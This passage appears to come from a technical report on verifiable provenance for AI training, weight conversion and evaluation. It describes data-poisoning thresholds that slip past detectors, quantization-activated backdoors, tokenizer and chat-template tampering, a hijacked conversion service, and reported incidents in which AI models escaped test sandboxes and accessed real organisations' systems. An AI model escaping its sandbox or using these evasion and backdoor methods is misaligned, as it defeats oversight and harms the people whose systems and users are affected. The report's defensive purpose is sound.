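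As in the shuffling stage, the hybrid can derive the seed from the data so that an insider cannot choose the order. Choi and colleagues compute the seed from the digests of all the documents plus a 32-bit number, and generate both the order and the random starting weights from it. Any change to a document changes the whole order, so a trainer who writes a harmful one cannot know in advance at which step the model will train on it, or what the weights will be then. The method also works for a sequence of datasets, with a new seed for each, so it would suit a model like K2-Horizon, whose developers prepared later stages after seeing earlier results.

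However, the trainer picks the 32-bit number, so they can repeat an experiment with different seeds. This lets them choose among about 4.3 billion possible orders. Taking the number from a public random source after signing D would remove that choice. Engineers may still have to depart from the order when the loss spikes, and the log then has to list every departure.

### Data and code added to a live run

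Training libraries that let people sideload data or code into a running job create a harder problem. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that this makes the control plane for training inputs more diverse and complicated than that of an ordinary build system. The hybrid records an addition only if it goes through the logged interface. This applies to code as well as data, since a modified loss function can change the weights in any way that extra documents could.

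The memory test of Choi and colleagues cannot reveal a document secretly added to the training data, because the auditor does not have that document to test. Rerunning a segment of training from its starting checkpoint works better. Choi and colleagues secretly added either 5% of program code or 50% more web text to one segment, and in both cases the rerun gave weights noticeably different from the reported ones. The weights had also moved unusually far during that segment, so an auditor would know which segment to rerun.

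Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tools miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and so cannot yet detect backdoors planted this way. The reruns have to tolerate small rounding differences between machines, and the effect of a small addition falls within that tolerance.

*PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to catch additions during training. After each training step, the trainer gives an auditor the starting weights, the declared batch, the settings and the new weights. The auditor repeats the step but updates only the last layers, so the check can run up to three times faster than the original step. If those layers differ too much from the trainer's, the auditor rejects the step.

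Seddik and colleagues tested this on fine-tuning of four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. For three of the models, checking only the final layer gave a clear signal when the trainer had poisoned about 10% of a batch. The fourth, Llama 3.2 1B, needed 50%, though checking a few more layers helped. On the smallest model, the method also detected one to three hidden extra training steps. The auditor needs the same hardware as the trainer, and they had not tried the method on pre-training or reinforcement learning.

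A threshold of 10% is far too high for a large run. A poisoned document of 1,680 tokens, the average length in Souly and colleagues' experiments, would make up about 0.03% of one OPEN-1B batch. An insider could add one such document to each of 250 batches, and the poisoned share of each batch would still be about 1/300 of the level that Seddik and colleagues detected. Bit-for-bit replay would expose even one extra document, but only if the auditor replayed the training step that used it.

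### Restarts and starting weights

Every restart is a new handoff, and the OPT-175B training run restarted more than a hundred times. If the training platform signs every checkpoint and checks the signature before loading, the hybrid keeps the run from restarting with a corrupted file. It does not automatically keep the run from restarting with the wrong genuine file, such as a checkpoint from an earlier step or from a parallel run on other data, because those files also have valid signatures.

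In the reference pipeline, each checkpoint's attestation fixes its place in the run's history. Before loading a checkpoint, the platform can require a log entry with its digest and the reason for choosing it. Going back to an earlier checkpoint is routine after a loss spike, so the platform should record the decision, not forbid it. The checkpoint's signature should also cover the optimizer state, the random-number generator states and the dataset position. If the position is wrong, the run will silently repeat or skip data after the restart.

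Even without signatures, a switch between runs leaves traces. Choi and colleagues joined the first half of one GPT-2 run to the second half of another and presented the result as a single run. The weights changed abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the data from before the join.

The starting weights matter just as much. If trainers could declare any starting weights, they could present the finished model as its own starting point, and any record of the data would be meaningless. Trainers who start from random weights can prove them with the seed, as above. But many developers now start from another company's model, and they can record its weights only as a file with a digest.

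Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, for example, describes a coding model built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a coding model trained from the newer Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. The hybrid can prevent anyone from swapping the file of starting weights, but its guarantee doesn't cover how those weights were produced. Cursor or Cognition could run every later stage perfectly and still inherit a backdoor from them. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend recording the provenance of a pre-trained model for this reason.

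### Who runs the check

Most of these checks share the weakness of explicit logging. The code that computes digests, follows the declared order and logs each batch normally runs inside the training job, which the training engineer controls. Checks run there protect well against disk errors and against attackers who can reach the storage but not the job, though they offer very little protection against the engineers themselves.

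Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore conclude that reaching a high SLSA level takes reusable training services that support GPUs and other accelerators, which ordinary build services rarely have to support.

A smaller change is to move only the data loading out of the job. A separate service, run by another team, would hold the only credentials for reading D. It would check each shard, put the sequences in the declared order, deliver them to the job and sign a list of what it had delivered. The example run would need only 9 megabytes per second, a small fraction of what a single server can deliver. To skip a batch, engineers would have to send the service a request, which it would log.

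Matching the job's record against storage logs takes less work, because the logs already exist and the run needs no changes. But storage logs record the location of each read, and usually not the content. If someone replaces a file without changing its name, the log looks normal. Reads from a cache on the training machines never reach the storage system, so they don't appear in its logs.

| Change | Loading service outside the job | Storage logs |
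|---|---|---|
| Altered shard | Prevents it | Miss it, unless they include digests or version numbers |
| Altered copy in a local cache | Prevents it, if the job keeps no cache of its own | Miss it |
| Skipped or repeated shard | Records what it delivered, not what the job then ignored or reused | Record missing reads, but miss repeats from a cache |
| Extra weight on some documents | Misses it | Miss it |
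| Different batch order | Prevents it, unless the job reorders what it receives | Record only the rough order of reads |
| Undeclared file from storage | Prevents it, if the job has no other access | Record it |
| Undeclared data from the network | Misses it, unless the platform blocks the connection | Miss it |
| Different checkpoint at restart | Prevents it, if checkpoints also go through the service | Record it |

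The loading service is clearly better, though users have to trust the team that runs it. The storage logs also become easier to interpret. If only the service is supposed to read training data, an investigator can search for reads by any other account instead of reconstructing which job used which file.

Neither can show what the job does with the data after delivery. Establishing that requires fixed training code, trusted hardware or reruns. A loading service outside the job makes reruns more useful, because the auditor can start from a list of inputs that the training engineer did not write.

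### Reinforcement learning

All of this assumes that D exists before the run begins, which is not the case in reinforcement learning. There, the model works on a task, such as repairing a bug, in an environment, a sandbox with the necessary files and tools. A grader, which may be software tests, another model or a person, scores the attempt. The model writes most of the text it learns from, and that text depends on its current weights, so no earlier stage can sign it. Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their protocol because nobody knows the data in advance.

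This affects a large and probably growing part of training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compared hundreds of ways to divide a fixed compute budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose with the budget, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. Those models are tiny, but some commercial developers have put a much larger share of compute into later training. Digital Applied, a digital agency, reports that Cursor used more compute on the later training of Composer 1.5 than went into pre-training its base model.

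Anthropic's figures suggest that post-training also has a large effect on capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the loss measured after pre-training does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. None of these sources gives the current split of compute between pre-training and post-training at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, but Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, compares the growing resource needs of post-training to those of pre-training at the beginning of 2023.

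A team can still fix in advance, and declare by digest, the task prompts, the container images for the environments, the code or weights of the graders, and the starting weights. A hermetic stage can build all of these except the weights. As with synthetic text, this does not work for a grader that runs on another company's servers.

A list made on the first day of training would not be enough for a run like Composer 2.5's. As the model improved, it began to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor selected and created harder ones throughout the run. The company used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version. To teach the model what it should have done, Cursor also inserted short hints at some points in the record of an attempt. A log would have to include every new task and hint, and ideally the system that generated each one would sign it before the model trained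 on it.

An environment can also be flawed even when its digest is correct. In one Composer 2.5 task, the model had to rebuild a deleted feature, but it recovered part of the missing code from a leftover cache file. A signed image would have contained the same file, and the grader would have rewarded the workaround. In another task, the model decompiled a program to reconstruct an interface. Cursor found these cases with software that monitored the model's behaviour, which is a good reason to keep records of the model's attempts as well as the inputs.

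Human feedback is another route for tampering. Chaudhuri and colleagues warn that a malicious rater could encourage wrong answers, and recommend recording who or what supplied the ratings. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites earlier studies in which tampering with the feedback data alone planted a trigger that made a model comply with harmful requests.

The hybrid's best option is to sign the data as soon as they are generated. For each attempt, the platform would store the full text, the score, and the digests of the task, the environment, the grader and the weights that the model was using. The optimizer's next update then has a fixed set of inputs, and an auditor can replay it like any other training step. The environments and graders should run outside the training engineer's control, because otherwise the engineer could supply false attempts with high scores.

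An auditor could also test whether the model wrote a stored attempt by computing how likely the recorded weights were to produce each token. Text from an unrelated source would usually look improbable, but text from a closely related model might not. This approach only records the data and doesn't prevent anything, and the amount of stored text could be enormous. The training methods are also still changing quickly. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) calls them "more art than science", so engineers are likely to keep adjusting these runs by hand.

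### Testing whether a log is complete

One way to look for missing log entries is to account for all the hardware. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every job with its owner, code, datasets and GPU-hours, and that an outside auditor check the log. The proposal is meant to verify an agreed slowdown in AI development, but the method could also reveal hidden training. If the logged GPU-hours add up to less than the time the company's GPUs were running, some jobs are missing from the log.

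Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too weak against a company that is trying to cheat, and estimate that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. For a 50-day run, 6% is three days of computing. Even perfect accounting would not reveal that someone had replaced a document with another of the same length, because the swap takes no extra time.

For one run, a complete bit-for-bit replay that ended in the released weights would show that they came from training on the prepared data, provided that the starting weights came from a verifiable seed or from a model the auditor already trusts. The auditor can replay many segments at once, each from its own checkpoint, but the replay takes at least as much total compute as the original training. OPEN-1B would be a good candidate, since a university or a public laboratory could carry out a run of its size.

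A blind trial could test whether checks that use less compute are good enough. One team would train several models of that size with exact arithmetic and a full log. A second team, with an engineer's access, would secretly change some of the runs. The changes would cover every class in the table and range from a single document to 5% of a segment. Auditors would then get the logs, the checkpoints and enough compute to repeat 1% or 10% of the training, and would try to identify which runs had been changed and where. If they reliably found the 5% additions but missed additions of 250 documents, a log with spot checks could support a claim that no large dataset went in unrecorded, but not a claim that no unrecorded data went in at all. The trial would need a separate set of reinforcement-learning runs, because in those the auditors would have to judge stored attempts for which no manifest existed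 beforehand.

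## From checkpoint to released file

A training log describes how the weights changed during training, but not how they became the file users download. The run writes checkpoints, the team selects a checkpoint or merges several to make the released weights, W, and a converter turns W into Q, the file people run. An attacker who cannot alter the training unnoticed could instead try to swap or change a file at any of these steps.

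### Checkpoints that the run declares itself

SLSA lets the control plane sign output digests that the job itself reports. SLSA's catalogue of threats includes forging such a digest and lists the mitigation as "None; this is not a problem", because the job could have copied the real file into its output anyway. If a malicious build claims the digest of a genuine package, its provenance still names the malicious repository as the source, so a verifier who expects the official repository rejects it.

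That argument assumes a verifier can recognise a bad job by its inputs. But the attacker may be an engineer on the official, logged training run. The engineer could fine-tune a copy of the model on a private machine and have the official run report the copy's digest as its checkpoint for step 80,000. The provenance would still list the expected code, data and platform, so every field a verifier compares would look right.

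The engineer might also manage to copy the file into the run, since the run isn't hermetic, but this would leave more traces. The largest K2-Horizon model has 375 billion parameters and takes up 750 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so copying in a file of that size would show up in the storage logs or as a large network transfer. With a false digest, the foreign file never has to be on the training platform.

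The control plane should therefore compute the digests of checkpoints itself, as it does for the hermetic stages. The storage service that receives each checkpoint can conveniently do this as the data arrive, then sign the digest together with the run's identity, the step number and the digest of the latest log entry. The signature shows that the training machines wrote this file at this point in the run. It doesn't show that training produced the contents, which an auditor could test by replaying the steps since the previous checkpoint.

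### The cost of signing every checkpoint

A rough calculation suggests that the delays from signing checkpoints are manageable, although Google's signing library left checkpoint signing off by default in 2024 because of them. A full checkpoint is much larger than the released weights because it includes the optimizer's state. A common arrangement needs 14 bytes per parameter, or 5.25 terabytes for a 375-billion-parameter model. One processor core computing digests at 1 gigabyte per second would need almost an hour and a half. If 500 machines each write and digest their own piece, the digests take about 10 seconds, and the platform then signs one short manifest of all 500.

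For a thousand checkpoints, that adds up to just under three hours if training stops each time. Training usually doesn't have to stop, because the storage service can do the work while the next steps run.

Storing the files costs more. A thousand full checkpoints of this size occupy 5.25 petabytes, so most teams would delete some of them. The signed digest of a deleted checkpoint still fixes its place in the run's history, but nobody can test that checkpoint or replay training from it. Anyone searching for the point at which a hidden behaviour appeared can use only the checkpoints the team kept.

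### Selecting, merging and editing weights

Teams often release a checkpoint other than the last one. An insider who helps choose it has some influence without tampering with anything, since every candidate has a genuine signature. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened one planted behaviour, so an insider who knew of a backdoor could argue for an earlier checkpoint in which it was stronger. The team could limit this influence by fixing a selection rule in advance, such as taking the checkpoint with the highest score on a named test. Otherwise, the log should at least record the candidates, their scores and who made the choice.

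Merging is easier to control. The K2-Horizon team merged five specialised models into one. In the simplest kind of merge, each weight in the result is a weighted average of the weights at the same position in the five models:

*w* = *c*₁*k*₁ + *c*₂*k*₂ + … + *c*₅*k*₅

Each merged weight is a sum of only five numbers, and a script can fix their order, so the merge is far easier to reproduce than a training step. The job would read 3.75 terabytes and could run on ordinary processors with no network. Its provenance should list the five coefficients and the digests of all five models. A verifier has to check the history of each model, because one model from someone's workstation can carry a backdoor into the merged weights even if the other four come from logged runs.

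Teams also edit checkpoints directly. Removing the optimizer state or renaming blocks of weights is simple to verify, since every weight should keep exactly the same value. Edits that change values are harder to judge. A script might apply a patch file containing several hundred megabytes of adjustments, and a hermetic stage would apply a malicious patch just as it would a good one. A patch produced by training needs a record from its own logged run.

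### A strong attestation on an unverified input

A hermetic converter can prove that Q is what the declared software makes from W, wherever W came from. This could easily mislead users, because the attestation for Q is the one closest to them and, in the hybrid, it carries a higher level than the one for the training run. Q could correctly be labeled Build Level 3 even if W came from an unknown person's laptop. A verifier should follow the chain back from Q through W to the checkpoints and report a level for each stage.

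With open models, the developer often signs and releases W, and someone else quantizes it and uploads Q. That person can sign Q too, but the signature shows only who published the file. Checking whether Q is a faithful conversion requires converting W again and comparing the results.

### Rebuilding popular quantized files

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) measured how often outsiders can do this for GGUF, a common file format for people running models on their own computers. Programs such as llama.cpp create and run these files.

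Many GGUF formats store weights in small blocks. Each block has a scale, and each weight is stored as a small whole number called a code. The weight is roughly the scale times the code. With a scale of 0.02, for example, a weight of 0.139 gets the code 7 and is decoded as 0.14. The converter tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest error. It can count some errors more than others by using an importance matrix, or imatrix, a file of statistics collected by running the model on sample text.

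In August 2026, Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and excluded two that had no GGUF weights. For each of the other 198, they checked whether an outsider could obtain the full-precision weights and any imatrix, and whether the file or the model's page recorded the converter's version and build environment, including the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings. None met all these conditions.

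The count is zero partly because GGUF has no field for the build environment. Nineteen model pages listed the llama.cpp release, but none listed a compiler or processor type. The weights and any imatrix were easier to find. They were available for 148 repositories if the original developer's weights count, and for 111 if the repository itself must include the full-precision file. A verifier can also guess the missing settings and check whether the result matches. Liu and Tsai found that this would work for at least three of the 198.

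They then tried to rebuild two files, one in a roughly 4-bit format and one in an 8-bit format, from each of four repositories by a publisher who discloses more than most. Using only the release, imatrix and format that the publisher had disclosed, they reproduced one of the eight files bit for bit. The model pages had left out two settings.

To reproduce the released file, a verifier needs to know the format of each tensor, or block of weights. The name "Q4_K_M" suggests a single format, but the publisher had stored some tensors at higher precision than the standard preset does. The finished file lists the formats in its header, so a verifier can copy them. For the smallest model, Liu and Tsai could match none of the 23 published variants from the name alone, but matched them all once they supplied the list.

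The other was floating-point contraction, a compiler setting that lets a program compute *a* × *b* + *c* in one operation, rounding once instead of after both the multiplication and the addition. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 gives 0 if the program rounds the product, 1.0201, to 1.02 before subtracting, and 0.0001 if it rounds only at the end. A difference this small can make the converter choose a different scale, which can change the stored codes.

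With both settings supplied, seven of the eight files matched on x86, the processor type in most servers, and five matched on arm64, which Apple's computers use. Two of the arm64 mismatches were harmless because the codes differed only in blocks of zeros and still represented the same numbers. One file matched on neither processor. It came from an older release of llama.cpp that adapts its code to the machine it is compiled on, and none of the six configurations Liu and Tsai tried reproduced the published bytes.

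A separate test with a newer release isolated the effect of the compiler's contraction setting. Output from default builds on the two processor types differed in three of four formats, but matched in all four once contraction was turned off. Developers of a packaging tool had already reported the problem and the fix, and Liu and Tsai confirmed both. Turning contraction off raised perplexity from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06%, which is within the measurement error, though they measured only one model in one format. In September 2026, a proposal to turn contraction off by default in llama.cpp was still open.

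These results are encouraging for the hybrid. A team that controls its own conversion can publish the compiled converter and declare it by digest, so outsiders don't have to guess how to build it. In Liu and Tsai's tests, the same program on the same machine gave identical output every time, but they tested only conversion on CPUs. Methods that quantize on GPUs, such as GPTQ and AWQ, may not give the same output each time, in which case users would have to rely on the attestation.

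### Tampering that honest differences can hide

Someone could start with a good checkpoint W but publish an altered file Q. If every honest rebuild from W gives the same bytes, comparing the digest of Q with the digest of a rebuild exposes any change. If honest rebuilds differ, a mismatch does not by itself prove tampering, and the verifier has to judge whether the differences look like normal variation between rebuilds.

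Liu and Tsai tested how well a verifier could do this. With a common 4-bit format, changing the compiler setting altered 0.22% of the weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations of the weights in the same tensor. Changing a code by one step typically moved a weight by 0.27 standard deviations, about 20 times as much. A verifier can therefore count the weights that moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations and raise an alarm if there are too many.

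The detection floor is the smallest amount of tampering that this count can distinguish from honest variation. It was 0.02% of the weights in a tensor when only the compiler setting on the arm64 machine differed, and up to 0.1% for builds that differed more. A verifier who did not know which of five pairs of builds to expect could reliably detect tampering only if it affected at least about 0.2% of the model's weights. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about 2 million altered codes could therefore go undetected.

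These floors apply to changes in random places. An attacker could instead change codes in blocks with small scales, where one step barely moves the weight. About 4.7 million codes in the same model could change this way without triggering the alarm, although such changes have little effect on the output.

Liu and Tsai did more damage with a targeted change, slightly altering the weights that represent a single word so that the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Every alteration stayed below the threshold, and the two other statistics they used did not detect the change either. The method worked on two of the three prompts they tried. They concluded that verification requires exact rebuilding, because even one altered code changes the digest.

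Rebuilding only a random sample of the file has the same weakness as checking a sample of shards. If an attacker has altered 100 of the 27 million groups of 256 weights in a 7-billion-parameter model, a verifier has to rebuild roughly 800,000 groups for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. The verifier would usually have to download all of W anyway to confirm that the sampled inputs are genuine.

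Exact rebuilding also can't detect malicious inputs. If someone chose the imatrix to cause harm, or if W itself is malicious, a correct rebuild produces the same harmful Q and the digests match.

### Weights that misbehave once quantized

The blind spot is serious because the weights W can be malicious without appearing so. Rounding turns many slightly different sets of weights into almost the same quantized weights Q. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can use this to prepare models that behave well at full precision and badly after an honest person quantizes them. It demonstrates the attack on three models and nine GGUF formats.

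For example, they prepared versions of Llama 3.1 8B for one 4-bit format. The version aimed at programming wrote secure code 99.9% of the time at full precision, compared with 71.5% for the original model, but only 20.0% after quantization. Another version mentioned a chosen brand in 0.6% of its answers before quantization and 86.9% afterwards. General capability scores changed little in either case.

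*Widening the Gap* (2026) extends the attack to AWQ, GPTQ and more complex GGUF formats, which earlier attacks had failed to compromise. A team can no longer avoid the attack just by choosing a more complex format.

In the hybrid, this kind of preparation would have to happen during the logged run, in a later edit, or in weights the team took from another company. The conversion stage would then produce the harmful file with an accurate attestation. The evaluation stage would miss the behaviour if it tested only W.

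Defenders can try to disturb the hidden behaviour during conversion. Egashira and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing them could restore a model's original level of security. The right amount depended on the model, and they found it only by trial and error. One amount was enough for Llama 3.1 8B, and ten times as much noticeably reduced its abilities, but the larger amount worked best for a smaller Qwen model.

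Later methods are more selective. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) runs the full-precision and quantized versions of each layer on the same harmless inputs, finds the main directions in which their outputs differ, and adds a small correction that restores the full-precision result in those directions. In one test on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, harmful requests succeeded 88% of the time after quantization and 2% of the time with a compact version of the correction, which used about 3% more memory. The method also worked against an attack like the one in *Widening the Gap*, which largely defeated the older defences tested.

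Seo and colleagues' method needs no knowledge of the attack, whereas tuning two of the earlier defences, QVec and FlipGuard, requires measuring how often the attack succeeds. But the method uses the full-precision model as its standard of good behaviour, so it can't remove a backdoor that already works in W. Seo and colleagues tested it on models with up to 3 billion parameters. An attacker who knows about the correction may find a way around it.

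A hermetic converter could include such a defence, but its output would no longer match that of an ordinary conversion. The team would have to declare the method and either the random seed for the noise or the stored correction. Otherwise an outside verifier could mistake the defence for tampering.

### The hijacked conversion service

Attackers can target a conversion service. Hugging Face ran a public service that converted PyTorch model files, which can contain executable code, into the safer Safetensors format, which stores only weights. The service then submitted the new file to the model's repository through an official bot. Any user could request a conversion of any public model.

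*Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, by the security company HiddenLayer, describes how a malicious model could take over the conversion service. The converter opened PyTorch files in a way that ran any code inside them. That code could read the access token of the service's bot, which would have let an attacker propose changes to any repository as the bot. HiddenLayer also showed on a replica of the service that the code could remain in place and alter later conversions for other users.

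The company's researchers ran code on the live service and confirmed that it could contact an outside server, but they did not take the token. They detected no compromise in one popular Google model that included a change from the bot, but they said someone might already have hijacked the service. A hijacking could have had a wide reach, since the bot had made 42,657 contributions, and Google and Microsoft had accepted some of its changes.

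HiddenLayer published the finding on 21 February 2024. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) had already listed the PyTorch conversion tool as vulnerable to arbitrary code execution eleven months earlier. An older version of Hugging Face's script opens the files without restrictions. A later version uses the `weights_only` setting, which is meant to load the weights without running arbitrary code.

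A hermetic stage would have prevented much of the damage even with the old script. Without network access, the code could not have sent the token anywhere, and a fresh environment for each job would have protected other users' models. But the malicious file could still have controlled its own conversion. A second platform would run the same code and might get the same bad result, so matching rebuilds would not expose the problem. The converter should therefore accept W only in a format that cannot contain code, or load it without running any code it contains.

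### Tokenizer, chat template and calibration data

A released model also needs files that contain no trained weights. One is the tokenizer, which turns text into tokens and the model's chosen tokens back into text. NVIDIA points out that tokenizer files are plain text that people can easily read and edit.

Divyanshu (2026), in *Tokenizer Tampering*, showed that changing one entry in this file can be enough for an attack. The model still picks the same token number, but the number now stands for different text. In one demonstration, the model chose a harmless command to list files, but the computer received a command to delete one. Other edits redirected web addresses or added a hidden action to every action the model took. The attack works with the Safetensors, ONNX and GGUF formats. Fine-tuning does not rebuild the vocabulary, so later versions of the model keep the change.

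The hybrid can detect such an edit using the vocabulary file that the data-preparation stage already declared by digest. The released tokenizer should contain the same entries. Comparing their digests may fail for legitimate reasons, because teams often add special tokens after pre-training, and GGUF stores the vocabulary inside the model file. The conversion stage can instead compare the entries one by one and allow only additions the team has declared.

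The chat template has no such counterpart in data preparation. It is a short program that arranges the user's messages, the system's instructions and the markers between them into the text the model reads. A malicious template could add a hidden instruction to every conversation, or only to those containing a certain phrase. Liu and Tsai cite two studies from 2026 that planted backdoors in the template without changing the weights. Teams should review templates as they review other code and take the released copy from a fixed version in a source repository.

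Calibration data influence the conversion. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate one publisher's imatrix from the same model and sample text, but none of the 186 entries matched exactly. The entries typically differed by only about 0.005%, yet using the new file changed 141 of the 335 tensors in Q. A team should therefore store and publish the imatrix and declare it by digest. If the team also declares the sample text and the program that produced the imatrix, an auditor can repeat the calculation and check that the differences are small, which would expose a crude substitution but might miss a subtle one.

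### What a conversion attestation should bind

Liu and Tsai recommend that whoever converts the checkpoint sign a manifest of the weights, conversion settings, calibration file, build environment and non-weight files. The manifest below adds what the hybrid pipeline needs.

| Item | Problem if the attestation omits it |
|---|---|
| Digest of W and of the attestation for W | Users see a faithful conversion of weights with no known history |
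| Digest of the compiled converter, its release, build settings and processor type | Honest rebuilds may differ and hide small changes |
| Format of every tensor | Rebuilds fail although nobody tampered |
| Digest of the imatrix, with its sample text | Nobody can repeat the conversion exactly |
| Tokenizer, chat template and settings files | The model's output can change while its weights stay the same |
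| Noise, seeds or corrections that the team added as a defence | A defence looks like tampering |
| Digest of Q, computed by the control plane | The job can claim a file that it did not make |

SLSA's provenance format can record all of this, but the standard does not require this particular list. A draft standard for attesting AI models calls for a digest of the quantization tool, which identifies the program, but a verifier on another platform can't learn from it how to build an equivalent one. Liu and Tsai suggest an SLSA profile for quantization that would make the missing fields mandatory.

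The attestation should also have separate digests for the tensors and the rest of the file. When llama.cpp's converter uses an imatrix, it writes the imatrix's local path into the output, so two people with identical weights can get different whole-file digests if they keep the imatrix in different folders. Using a fixed folder name inside the container prevents this difference, and separate digests make it easy to find if it occurs anyway.

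## Whether evaluation can be hermetic and what it can catch

The conversion records show whether Q is the right file, but not whether it is a good model. Provenance isn't meant to show that, and in a footnote to Google's white paper, Chaudhuri and colleagues leave the quality of a model's behaviour to future papers. Only the evaluation stage examines behaviour directly, so a team might hope to accept an unverified training run if the finished model passes trustworthy tests. Whether that works depends on how far the tests can follow the build rules and what kinds of tampering they can detect.

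### Tests that fit the rules

An exam with fixed questions and a fixed scorer is easy to make hermetic because the team can declare every input by digest. The inputs are Q, the questions, the correct answers, the scoring script and the harness, the software that puts the questions to the model and collects the replies.

Free-text answers need a grader, which is often another language model. If the grader has open weights, it can be a declared input. If it runs on another company's servers, the job can't be hermetic, just as when a remote model generates training text. Grading by human raters can't be hermetic either, because they can't work inside a sandbox.

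When a remote model or raters judge the answers, the team can still make the rest of the evaluation hermetic. One hermetic job generates the answers, and another computes the score from the signed judgements. An outsider can then repeat everything except the judging.

Some agent tests, in which a model uses tools over many steps, are easier to isolate than others. A task such as repairing a bug fits in a container that holds the code and its tests. A task that involves browsing or attacking networks needs either a convincing copy of outside systems or access to the real ones. *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the testing company Irregular considers internet access necessary to fully test a model's cybersecurity abilities.

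Outside testers of a closed model usually don't have its weights, so their harness has to send each question to the developer's servers. Even if everything else runs offline, that connection stays open, and the testers can't compute a digest of the weights that produced the answers.

### Answers that vary with the load on the server

A hermetic test may still not be reproducible. Language models normally choose each token partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token. Even then, the same question often produces different answers on different runs.

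Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, measured the effect on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. The lab asked for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

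Thinking Machines Lab found that the variation comes mainly from batching, as it does with the neural filters in data preparation. A server groups requests that arrive together, and the rounding changes with the size of the batch. A user can't see how many other people are using the server, so the answers seem to change at random. People often blame parallel hardware, whose cores finish in an unpredictable order, but the usual operations for generating text don't depend on that order. The same matrix multiplication on the same GPU gave identical results 1,000 times in a row.

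The lab's remedy is to make the order of every sum independent of batch size. This slowed matrix multiplication by about 20%, because the software could no longer pick the fastest method for each size. The attention step, in which the model relates each token to earlier ones, needed more work. With all the changes, the 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on an 8-billion-parameter model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds without the changes, 55 seconds with them, and 42 seconds after the lab improved the attention step. The lab had put little effort into optimising the code.

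In the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode based on this work for SGLang, a program for serving models. An evaluator can now switch the feature on instead of writing it. A hermetic job might not need it. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a server gives the same output whenever it receives exactly the same set of requests. An isolated job has no other users, so its batches will be the same each time if the harness also fixes how the questions are grouped.

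Neither approach works across different hardware or software versions, so the attestation has to specify the hardware and the software versions used. If an evaluation is repeatable, a second party can rerun it and compare the digest of all the answers with the original. Otherwise, someone who gets 70.8% instead of 71.2% has to decide whether the gap is honest variation, as verifiers must with inexact conversions. The problem is worst for long agent tasks, because one different token early on can change the model's later actions.

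### Sandboxes that were open

Several incidents in 2026 showed that testers can be wrong about whether a test is offline. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organisations during tests in Irregular's environments. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open without either company knowing. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the incidents in six of them.

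That review missed a set of transcripts in which Anthropic later found a fourth incident, dating from January and reported in September. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts from tests, training environments and other sources, and found no more cases of similar severity. Anthropic had discovered the problem about six months after the earliest known incident.

Other developers had the same experience. OpenAI reported that its models had also reached the public internet from a misconfigured Irregular environment after being told they could not. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google confirmed Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, and Semafor includes a model from Meta among the cases.

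Accounts of the cause differ slightly. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the internet access as unintentional. A source quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) said that the sandboxes had internet access for realism, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures. On either account, some of the people who relied on the tests misunderstood where the boundary was. If they had signed an attestation that the tests ran offline, it would have been false even with a genuine signature.

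An isolated environment can fail even when it is configured correctly. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, and Anthropic then began its review. An ordinary build job may contain malicious code, but it rarely searches for new weaknesses in its own sandbox.

The build rules block network access mainly to keep undeclared files out, whereas in these incidents the harm went outward. Network access also undermines the score, because the model may look up a solution online, which would be an undeclared input.

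Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks outside cybersecurity testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation and, by default, to block all connections except to the model. It also asks them to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test, and to monitor its actions throughout.

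In the hybrid, the control plane should check that the sandbox is isolated, because the evaluation team may have made the mistake. Before each test, it can try to reach several outside addresses from inside the sandbox and confirm that every attempt fails. That shows only that the connection was closed at the start. A traffic log kept outside the sandbox covers the rest of the run, and the attestation for S can include the log's digest.

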